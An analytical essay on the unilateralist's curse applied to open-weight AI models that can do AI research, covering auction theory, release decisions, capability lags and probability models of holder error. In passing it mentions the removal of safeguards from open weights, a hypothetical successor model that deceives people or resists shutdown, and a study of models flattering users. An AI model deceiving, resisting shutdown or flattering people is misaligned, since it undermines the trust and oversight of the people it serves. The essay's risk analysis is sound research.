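# The unilateralist's curse when thousands of people hold AI models that can do AI research

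## What is the unilateralist's curse, and why does it arise with open-weight AI?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to take harmful steps too often when any member can act alone, because the member with the highest estimate of a step's value decides for everyone. The name comes from Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), a working paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg published the full version in the journal Social Epistemology as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They call such a step an initiative, meaning something that any one member can do and that affects the whole group.

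Suppose an initiative would do more harm than good, but nobody knows this for sure. Each person who could carry it out estimates its value, some too low and some too high. Those whose estimates fall below zero do nothing, but this doesn't stop anyone else. The initiative goes ahead if even one person's estimate is above zero. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them will overestimate its value by enough to act.

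Excessive caution does much less damage, because if a few people pass up a good initiative, somebody else will almost certainly take it. So the group's mistakes are mostly harmful initiatives that somebody takes, especially when the harm is mild enough to be easy to miss.

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when everyone in the group cares only about the common good. They don't have to be optimists either, since the effect appears even when overestimates and underestimates of an action's value are equally common. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Nineteen study the idea and decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and cools the planet on its own.

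### Thomas Austin's rabbits

One of their historical cases comes from Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Victoria, had about two dozen rabbits shipped from England to hunt. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm and might provide a touch of home". Six years later he told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his estate. The rabbits spread at about 100 kilometres a year, and they still cost Australian farming about $200 million annually.

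Bostrom and colleagues write that Australia had virtually no wild rabbits before Austin, though many people could have introduced them. Later genetic work supports their main point, that one person's introduction was enough to cause the invasion. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compared DNA from 187 rabbits. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one closely related group that stretched across the continent, and the researchers traced it to Austin's shipment. The history is less simple than Bostrom and colleagues' version, though, because settlers had been bringing in rabbits since 1788. Those earlier rabbits were mostly domestic and either died out or stayed near where people had released them, while Austin's shipment included wild ones.

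Many earlier settlers had done something that looked much the same, without serious consequences, rather than holding back after weighing the danger. Their experience may have made Austin's optimism seem reasonable. He also wanted something to shoot, which is a private motive rather than a concern for the common good. The case fits the curse in a narrower way, because one man's guess about the harm decided the outcome for a continent, and nobody has been able to reverse it since.

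### Auctions and juries

The unilateralist's curse is related to an older idea in economics, the winner's curse. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described it in 1971, and Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, gave the standard account. Several companies bid for the right to drill on the same piece of land. The oil is worth the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much there is, so each company relies on its own geologists. Even if the geologists are right on average, their estimates vary a great deal. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner tends to be the company whose geologists overestimated the most. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a bidder who wins against fifty others ought to feel "ill". In statistical terms, the auctions a company wins are not a random sample of its bids (extract from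 Thaler's later book, Fortune, 2025).

An experiment that Thaler describes shows how little the average estimate matters. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students at Boston University. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The winner was usually someone who had overestimated the jar's value, even though the students as a group had underestimated it.

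The winner's curse arises only when there is a fact that bidders can be wrong about. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) distinguishes common values from private ones. Diamond dealers bidding on a rough stone are all estimating the same resale price, so the highest estimate is probably too high. People bidding for dinner with a celebrity are each deciding what the evening is worth to them, and the highest bidder may simply like the celebrity most. The unilateralist's curse resembles the diamond auction because it concerns people who estimate the same quantity and get it wrong by different amounts.

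A profit-seeking bidder who overbids loses their own money, which gives them at least some reason to be more careful next time. By contrast, when someone misjudges an initiative, most of the harm falls on other people, and if the initiative is irreversible, they may not get another chance to be more careful.

The other useful comparison is with the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which shows that large groups can be very good at finding the truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, it concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, all are equally reliable, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

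Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the "obverse" of this theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to move closer to the truth while its highest estimate tends to move further above it. Condorcet's result is about majorities rather than averages, but the contrast with the highest estimate holds for both. If the twenty countries had voted, they would have rejected the sulphate plan by nineteen to one, even with the same estimates. Adding competent people makes a group that votes safer, but it makes a harmful step more likely when any member can go ahead alone.

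### What the model assumes

The 2016 paper expresses this as a simple formula for how the danger grows with the number of actors. The formula relies on four assumptions, all of which are open to question for AI.

- The actors share a goal. They all want what is best overall and disagree only about whether the initiative would achieve it. In the notes to the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues point out that self-interested actors can go wrong in a further way, because what is good for them may be bad for everyone else.
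- Their errors are independent, so that one actor's mistake tells you nothing about another's. This is a strong assumption. People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence or methods. That weakens a jury, because errors no longer cancel out, but it also weakens the curse, because a crowd that thinks alike has fewer separate chances of producing one wild overestimate.
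- One actor is enough. Whoever decides to take the initiative needs nobody else's consent or help.
- The value of the initiative does not depend on who takes it. A careful actor and a careless one would bring about the same result.

Irreversibility makes the curse worse but is not required for it. Bostrom and colleagues argue that a milder form remains even when others can undo the step, because undoing it takes resources and they may notice the damage late. The curse can also lead to too little action. When any one member of a group can block a good initiative, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can with a veto, the member with the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome.

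In one of the first published replies, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford, accepted the argument but doubted that it often matters in practice. He observed that societies already have institutions that catch over-optimistic individuals. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to find the problem. Most entrepreneurs fail, but the economy still gains from their trying. Armstrong thought the curse deserved most attention where such protection is missing, namely with small chances of extreme harm, in poorly regulated areas, and with new technologies. He named future AI, as distinct from the AI of 2016, as a case of all three.

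### From a few companies to thousands of holders

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer may still keep the training data and code private; *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines openness by the availability of the weights alone. Intermediate forms of release exist, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also uses the availability of the weights as the dividing line, because release becomes irreversible at that point.

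The models that matter most here are research-capable, meaning they can do a substantial share of AI research and engineering with little human help. Someone with such a model could use it to train a more powerful successor, for instance, or to find a cheap way of giving other models a dangerous skill and then post the method online. Either would be an initiative in the sense of the 2016 paper, and one person might sincerely expect it to benefit science or defence when most others would expect a disaster.

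While a model stays closed, its users cannot take such a step without the developer's cooperation. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off accounts. The number of independent deciders is therefore roughly the number of companies that have built a model that strong, however many customers they have.

Publishing the weights removes that check. The Next Web points out that a company can withdraw a product but cannot "un-publish" a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. Built-in safeguards do not help much because, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, users can train them away. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts thousands of variants with the safeguards deliberately removed. Each holder, meaning anyone with a copy of the weights and the means to run it, can now decide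 alone.

People who download an open-weight model may not have the means to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a model is available and whether people can use it, and the largest models need hardware that few individuals own. The number of downloads therefore overstates the number of deciders, probably by a lot, but there are still likely to be far more deciders than the handful of companies at the frontier.

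The size of the jump also depends on timing. If open-weight models trailed closed ones by many years, the steps available to their holders would mostly be ones that the leading companies had examined long before and that others had had time to prepare for. When open-weight models reach a capability within months of the leading closed ones, that lead time almost disappears. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at less than a year. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

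### Two separate decisions

With open-weight AI the curse can arise at two points, and it is easy to run them together.

The curse first arises when a developer decides whether to publish the weights of a model that can do AI research. The initiative is the release, and the group is the few organisations able to train such a model, each of which acts alone. Transformer describes the choice as resting solely on each developer's judgement. *Beyond the Binary*, which surveys the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, finds no commonly adopted standard for when a release is acceptable.

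Developers and their allies disagree about the value of openness. In the summer of 2026, dozens of companies signed an open letter, posted by Microsoft (2026), urging the American government to support open-weight models to widen access and competition. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". PPC Land reports that he also conceded that open weights may carry a higher risk of misuse because guardrails are hard to apply and use is hard to monitor.

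The letter is about what governments should allow, and signing it doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything. Google and OpenAI both signed, and both still depend on selling access to closed models (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). But if one leading developer releases a capability openly, everyone can get it, even if all the others keep it closed. The curse is a reason to worry only about releases that do more harm than good, and by Amodei's own account, many releases do not.

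The holders make the later decision about what to do with the weights. They are a far larger and more mixed group, and some of them have no interest in the common good. The developer cannot control their choices through licence conditions, which are hard to enforce and, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* observes, easy for malicious users to ignore.

A developer who publishes a model's weights creates the group of holders who then decide how to use it, so any estimate of the value of publishing has to include what the most optimistic holder will do. A developer who thinks only of the typical user, who is probably harmless and may be doing something useful, will overestimate that value. The developer also decides only once for each model, while holders can keep deciding for as long as copies exist. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when such situations repeat, the group takes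 too many initiatives overall.

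## How many holders could take a step that matters?

The unilateralist's curse applies to a step only if one holder can do most of the damage while everyone else holds back. Overfishing does not meet this condition, because one boat barely reduces the stock and the harm depends on how many boats overfish. For steps like this, the average holder's behaviour matters most, and a single reckless holder matters little. Four steps seem most worrying with research-capable open-weight models, and not all of them meet the condition.

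### Which steps can one holder take alone?

One holder is enough to publish a dangerous method or finding. Posting it takes almost no computing power, and deleting the post rarely helps. In late 2026 the security company ThreatBook withdrew CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool for automating cyberattacks, from the code-sharing site GitHub after attackers used it for break-ins. Users had already copied the project more than 1,300 times, and independent copies stayed online, according to *Open source* on the news feed AIAIAI.FYI.

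Publishing improved weights also takes only one holder, but most modified versions change little. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports that developers have built more than 170,000 variants of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026). A variant matters for its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. The hundredth model without safeguards adds almost none, but a version with a dangerous ability that no other open model has could add a lot.

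Using automated research to build a stronger model without safety checks is harder to classify. A holder who does this has copies of a model design experiments, write code and train a successor, then puts the successor to work without testing whether it deceives people or resists shutdown. If the successor is too capable for others to defend against, one holder is enough to endanger them. But most holders who tried this would end up with a model weaker than those anyone can already download, and would endanger hardly anybody. To pose a danger, a holder would need a great deal of computing power or a much cheaper way to train.

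Unsupervised research agents mostly do harm that adds up across many agents. An agent is a model that works through a long task using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. An unattended one will most likely waste money, break something of its owner's or fill a website with junk. Thousands of them burden everybody, partly because they make a dangerous one harder to spot. 凤凰网 reports that about one in seven new repositories (project folders) on Hugging Face in September 2026 came from software that identified itself as an AI agent.

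One careless owner is enough to matter only when the agent does something irreversible, such as posting a dangerous finding. Even then, the unilateralist's curse describes the case badly, because it assumes that people act on their own estimates of an action's value. An owner who leaves an agent running overnight may not have estimated the value of what it does.

### How close are open-weight models to the frontier?

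In early December 2026 the most capable open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on November 4. The most capable American one was Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they trailed closed models. For each model, Raschka counted the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index of ability to the day the open model's weights became public.

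Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on release, matching Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because a month had passed without a better open model. Ergo was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lag is longer.

Other estimates are similar. Hugging Face's fall report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), gives a range of two to five months, according to 凤凰网. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a figure of 4.4 months and cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI.

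Mozilla based its figure on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how each model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the chance is 50% is the model's time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, and the model itself usually finishes much faster than a person would. Mozilla estimated that closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months then means:

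closed horizon ÷ open horizon = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

At any given moment, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one. Mozilla calls this estimate a simplified reproduction of METR's work, and it rests on very few open models. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which runs to May 2026, lists no open-weight model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025.

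It isn't clear that the lag is shrinking. Dborin (2026) averaged it over 18 benchmarks and found it almost flat, at just under five months. In June 2026, in *Prediction*, Dborin also extended the trend on one popular index and predicted, half in jest, that open models would catch up on December 3, 2026. On that day Raschka, using a related index from the same company, found them 93 days behind. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, about the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro two years later.

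Open-weight models have become more capable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025. They consider Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

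### Can these models do AI research?

General scores are weak evidence of how well a model can do AI research, which involves choosing what to try as well as building it. In a November METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

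Models do worse at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that time horizons mislead even about engineering. It compares estimates extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

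Inside at least one company, though, AI already seems to speed up research a great deal. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because, as METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam's figures and METR's conclusion can both be right, since a model that often fails at messy tasks may still save a lot of time for people who know when to rely on it.

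Open-weight models have more uneven results. On the software engineering test DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%. Most of the open models tested scored below 10% (凤凰网 reports both sets of results).

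A holder can therefore download a model that is very good at programming and much weaker at science. Open models match the best closed ones within months at writing and running experiments, but the evidence that they do so in scientific work is much weaker. The model's weakness in science matters less if the holder is a competent researcher who can supply the ideas.

### From downloads to research runs

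Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, and the popular ones have millions of downloads each. Most of these downloads are irrelevant here because they are of small models. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (华尔街见闻, 2026), a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer report, breaks downloads down by number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date. Models with more than 100 billion, which include all the leading open models, account for 1%.

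#### Running the largest models

According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. Even if each parameter takes only half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a holder would need eighteen of them just to load the model. Many companies and universities have that much hardware.

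People with less hardware have to use weaker models. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on one server scores ten points below the top of a general index, and the best one for a single chip scores 23 below. In September 2026 the best open model trailed the best closed model by only three points. A small holder therefore loses more ability from the shortage of hardware than from the closed labs' secrecy.

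Renting avoids some of this. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. On DeepSWE's software tasks, GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task and Claude Fable 5 cost $13.41. At those prices, $10,000 buys about 2,500 attempts with the open GLM-5.3 and about 750 with the closed Claude Fable 5.

Someone who rents a model from a hosting service isn't quite a holder, because the host can refuse requests or close the account. But a determined customer can switch hosts, or rent servers and load the weights themselves.

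Licences do little to reduce the number of holders. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists the terms of the main releases. DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 have permissive licences, which let people use and modify them freely. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that run the model for customers to make a separate agreement above a $20 million threshold. GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review above $10 billion. Conditions like these affect large businesses but not private research groups.

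There seems to be no public count of the people and organisations able to run a model of this size. Thousands is a reasonable guess if we include those who rent bare machines, and many of them know how to do research. At the latest round of the three main AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered papers that used only closed ones by three to one, according to 凤凰网. These researchers publish for a living, so they are the natural group to worry about when the step is publishing a finding.

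#### Training something new

Even fewer holders could carry out a serious research run, such as training a large new model from scratch or running thousands of agents on experiments for months. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. The main American originals came from Thinking Machines Lab, Nvidia and Arcee AI. Including the Chinese developers and the closed labs, probably a few dozen organisations worldwide could carry out such a run.

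The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power for their own AIs as ordinary users do. This was an offhand remark, not a measurement, but even a gap of 1,000 times would keep nearly all holders out of a race to train the strongest model.

#### What falling costs change

As costs fall, people move up these tiers. Mozilla estimates that the price of running a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell about sixtyfold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. Prices sometimes rise, as when DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August 2026. Still, an ability that needs several servers today will probably need only one before long.

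Whether cheaper computing makes a step more dangerous depends on what the step requires. Some dangers require only a fixed level of ability, such as being able to work out a harmful method. As prices fall, more holders reach that level, and none drop back below it. Other dangers depend on being ahead of everyone else, and cheaper computing helps much less with those because the large companies can buy more of it too. If the amount of computing that a fixed budget buys tripled every year, it would take more than eight years to grow 10,000-fold, and by then the companies would have advanced as well.

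The effective number of holders counts only people who could really take the step and whose judgements are independent. It is smaller than even these tiers suggest, because many holders use models from the same few families and read the same safety evaluations. The risk rises with this effective number, which differs for each step. It might be thousands for publishing a finding and a few dozen for training a model that overtakes the frontier.

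### Can careful holders contain a reckless one?

The gap in computing power suggests an objection to the whole argument. Careful actors in Bostrom and colleagues' model can only decline to act, but a real company with a better AI model and far more computing power can discover a danger first, prepare a defence, and then block what a reckless holder does or repair the damage. The most optimistic holder would still take the step, but would no longer decide the outcome.

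Several facts support this. The leading companies have private models stronger than any on sale, and Anthropic's research appears to be speeding up. A lag that stays constant in months also becomes a wider gap in ability as progress accelerates. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, then by Mozilla's estimate of the lag, closed models would handle tasks 2.3 times as long as open ones can, up from 1.74 times.

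The companies' lead does not make them careful, however. Mowshowitz accepts that they are far ahead, but thinks their own race towards self-improving AI would probably kill everyone if it happened this quickly. Readers who agree will not be reassured that these companies are supposed to contain the other holders. The defenders also have to notice the step in time, which is difficult when a holder is working privately on their own machines.

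The main reply to the objection is that some steps need very little computing power and some cannot be undone. Getting clear instructions for making a weapon, and help when the laboratory work goes wrong, takes only a tiny fraction of the computing power of a research run. If someone circulates a document, a company with 10,000 times as much computing power has no obvious way to use that power to stop it from spreading.

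A three-month lead helps only if it is long enough to build and distribute a defense. Three months may be enough to fix a flaw in widely used software and get most people to install the fix, but it is much too short to develop a vaccine against a new pathogen and get it to billions of people.

The containment side is mostly right at present about automated research aimed at a stronger model. An ordinary holder who skips the safety checks will produce something weaker than what the leading companies already have. The exceptions are the few dozen organisations with enough computing power to compete, and anyone who discovers a far cheaper way to train models. Such a discovery would be most dangerous if it were posted publicly, because every holder could then use it.

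The reply is right about publishing a dangerous method, unless a quick fix exists. Thousands of people could release the information, and the careful holders would have no means of withdrawing it.

Defenders with stronger models can limit the harm from some uses of improved weights, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before an attacker with those weights can exploit them. They can do much less about abilities that help an attacker in the physical world, and copies of the weights remain available if a defence later fails.

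Defenders should usually be able to contain any one unsupervised agent, because an agent running on modest hardware is far less capable than a large company's security team. But if agents keep multiplying as they have on Hugging Face, defenders will have to sort through many harmless ones to find the few that matter, and an agent can post something in a moment that nobody can take back.

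## How fast does the danger grow with the number of holders?

Bostrom and colleagues give a formula for the chance that at least one member of a group takes a harmful step. It assumes that the holders share the same aims and are naive, meaning that each acts whenever their own estimate of the step's value is positive, without asking why others have held back.

### The formula

V* is the step's true value, which is negative if the step does more harm than good. Nobody can observe V* directly. Each holder's estimate equals V* plus an error, which is positive if the holder is too optimistic. F(x) is the chance that a holder's error is x or less.

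A holder acts when V* plus the error is above zero, so the error has to be larger than −V*. If the true value is −1, only holders who overestimate it by more than 1 will act. The formula follows in three steps:

1. The chance that any one holder holds back is F(−V*).
2. If the errors are independent, the chance that all N holders hold back is F(−V*)^N.
3. The chance that at least one of them acts is what remains:

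P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues use normally distributed errors (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. About one holder in six overestimates by more than 1, one in 44 by more than 2, and one in 741 by more than 3. At V* = −1, each holder has an 84.1% chance of holding back. The chance that five holders all hold back is 0.841^5, or 42%, so the chance that at least one acts is 58%.

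The 2016 paper says the chance that at least one of five agents acts is 50% when the action's value is near −1, and the exact value is −1.13. Less harmful actions are much more likely to be taken, with an 84% chance at −0.5. The paper also says that the chance at −1 passes 50% with just four agents, but it is actually 49.9%.

Holders are much less likely to miss a good step than to take a bad one. If a step's true value is +1, all five holders would hold back only about once in 10,000 times. If its true value is −1, at least one of them would take it 58% of the time.

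### Five labs and five thousand holders

The table compares five holders, roughly the number of leading labs, with 5,000, a round figure for the people who could publish a dangerous finding. The middle column stands for the few dozen organisations that could train a large new model. All errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.

| True value V* | 5 holders | 50 holders | 5,000 holders |
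|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 58% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 11% | 68% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 99.9% |
| −4 | 0.016% | 0.16% | 15% |
| −5 | 0.00014% | 0.0014% | 0.14% |
| Even bet at | −1.13 | −2.20 | −3.64 |

These figures, and the others calculated from the model below, are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured V* for a real step or how widely holders' estimates of it vary.

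While the chance that somebody acts is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of holders. For a step with a value of −4, a thousandfold increase in holders, from five to 5,000, multiplies the chance by about 925. But the range of harmful steps that somebody will probably take grows slowly. The same increase moves the value at which action is an even bet by only 2.5 standard deviations, from −1.13 to −3.64, and another thousandfold increase, to five million holders, would move it by only 1.5 more. Very large errors are so rare in a normal distribution that it takes a far larger group to produce a slightly larger error. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) shows that the largest of N normal errors grows roughly as √(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm.

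Moving from five labs to thousands of holders therefore matters most for moderately harmful steps, between about −2 and −4. At least one of five labs would probably take a step at −1 anyway, and almost certainly none of even 5,000 holders would take one at −5. At −3, it is very unlikely that any of the five labs would act, but at least one of 5,000 holders almost certainly would.

The expected loss is the chance that someone acts times the size of the harm. Its maximum rises from about 0.58 with five holders, for steps with a value near −1, to about 3.1 with 5,000 holders, for steps with a value near −3.2. A thousand times as many holders make the maximum expected loss a little over five times as large.

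#### What the units mean

A true value of −3 means that the harm is three times the standard deviation of the holders' errors. A catastrophe can therefore be close to zero on this scale if the holders' estimates of it vary enough.

Armstrong expects this for small chances of extreme harm. There is little data on such risks, so each person's conclusion depends heavily on the theory they start from. Views then differ widely, which Armstrong says makes the curse worse.

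The spread of opinion can matter as much as the number of holders. If the errors double, a step at −4 moves to −2, and the chance that at least one of five labs takes it rises from 0.016% to 11%. If the errors stay the same but the number of holders grows from five to 5,000, the chance rises to 15%. A few labs that disagree widely about a poorly understood danger can be almost as risky as thousands of holders who have good evidence.

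### When holders make the same mistakes

The table assumes independent errors, but many holders will read the same papers and ask the same AI models for advice. To represent this, split each error into a part that everyone shares and a private part. If every pair of holders has correlation ρ, then:

error = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × private part

The shared part and each holder's private part are independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1. Adding holders tends to raise the largest private part but does not change the shared part. A proof in *Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights* (2020) uses the same split to study the largest of many correlated values.

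For 5,000 holders and a step at −3, correlation has a large effect:

| Correlation between errors | Chance that somebody acts | Average number who would act, if anyone would |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 23 |
| 0.77 | 8% | 82 |
| 1 | 0.13% | 5,000 |

As correlation rises, action becomes less likely, but each holder is as likely to be wrong as before, so holders are more likely to be wrong at the same time. With a correlation of 1, the group behaves like one person, so on the rare occasions when one holder is wrong, all of them are.

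If one holder can do all the damage, it hardly matters that 81 others would have done the same, and correlation between holders' mistakes makes the group safer. A shared mistake is worse when the harm depends on how many people act, or when safety depends on somebody noticing the danger and preparing a defence, since the people who should be preparing it may have made the same mistake.

#### Do AI models share mistakes?

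There is good evidence that different AI models make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions with known answers. The three models came from different companies, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These are old models, but newer ones may be no more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors.

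In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the expected figures would have been less than one pair and 99.99%.

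A holder who asks several models whether a step is safe may therefore trust their agreement too much. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same to the user whether its members are all right or all wrong.

Choosing models from different developers seems to reduce shared errors only slightly. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using the models' internal activity to tell which claims they accepted. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. But in same-family pairs, both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the models' activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family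 pairs.

#### Do people absorb those mistakes?

Correlated models matter here only if holders follow their advice, and the evidence on that is weaker. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of economic decisions and asked which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI model before choosing. The model tended to flatter people and support what they already thought, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

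Part of this convergence was probably towards the truth, because the conversations made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The convergence therefore doesn't show that people copied the model's errors. If AI advice reduces everybody's errors, it makes a harmful step less likely by improving people's judgement, which is better than only making their errors more alike.

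Spiro looked for copied errors more directly by comparing forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus from before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but progress towards the correct answers explained the shift. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the estimated size. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to defer to the models.

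Holders of open-weight models may also become less alike over time, because they can modify the models that advise them. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the model to be more flattering, people's choices converged less. A holder who trains a model to agree with them may keep their original opinion and become more confident in it.

#### Why the effective number is hard to pin down

Kohli estimated that the nine judges were worth only about two independent votes, using a standard formula:

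effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Here k is the number of judges. For 5,000 holders with a correlation of 0.5, the same formula also gives about two. But these holders are less safe than two independent ones. They have a 29% chance of taking a step at −3, compared with 0.3% for two independent holders.

The formula applies to averages and votes, where an extra voter adds little if most of the error is shared. But an extra holder still has a private error, which may be the one large enough to cause action. The effective number of holders depends on how harmful the step is, as well as on who could take it. When the step's value is −3, the 5,000 correlated holders are as dangerous as about 260 independent ones, and when it is −4, they are as dangerous as nearly 1,000.

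The count is simpler if holders fall into separate groups whose members think exactly alike. If 5,000 people form 50 such groups, they make 50 independent judgements, so the 50-holder column of the first table applies. Majumdar and colleagues use similar reasoning for variables that are strongly correlated only with their neighbours.

Shared errors may also be biased in one direction. The three models in Spiro's test all overestimated how likely events were, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. If a popular model made every holder one standard deviation too optimistic about a step at −4, they would treat it like a step at −3. The chance that at least one of 5,000 otherwise independent holders acts would then rise from 15% to 99.9%. An equal amount of shared pessimism would lower the chance for a step at −3 from 99.9% to 15%.

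### Repeated chances

A holder who decides against a step today can reconsider it next month. Suppose 5,000 holders face a step at −4 twelve times and make new, independent errors each time. The chance that somebody acts at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.146)^12 ≈ 85%

In the formula, this is the same as asking 60,000 holders once. Twelve different steps, each at −4, would also give an 85% chance that somebody takes at least one.

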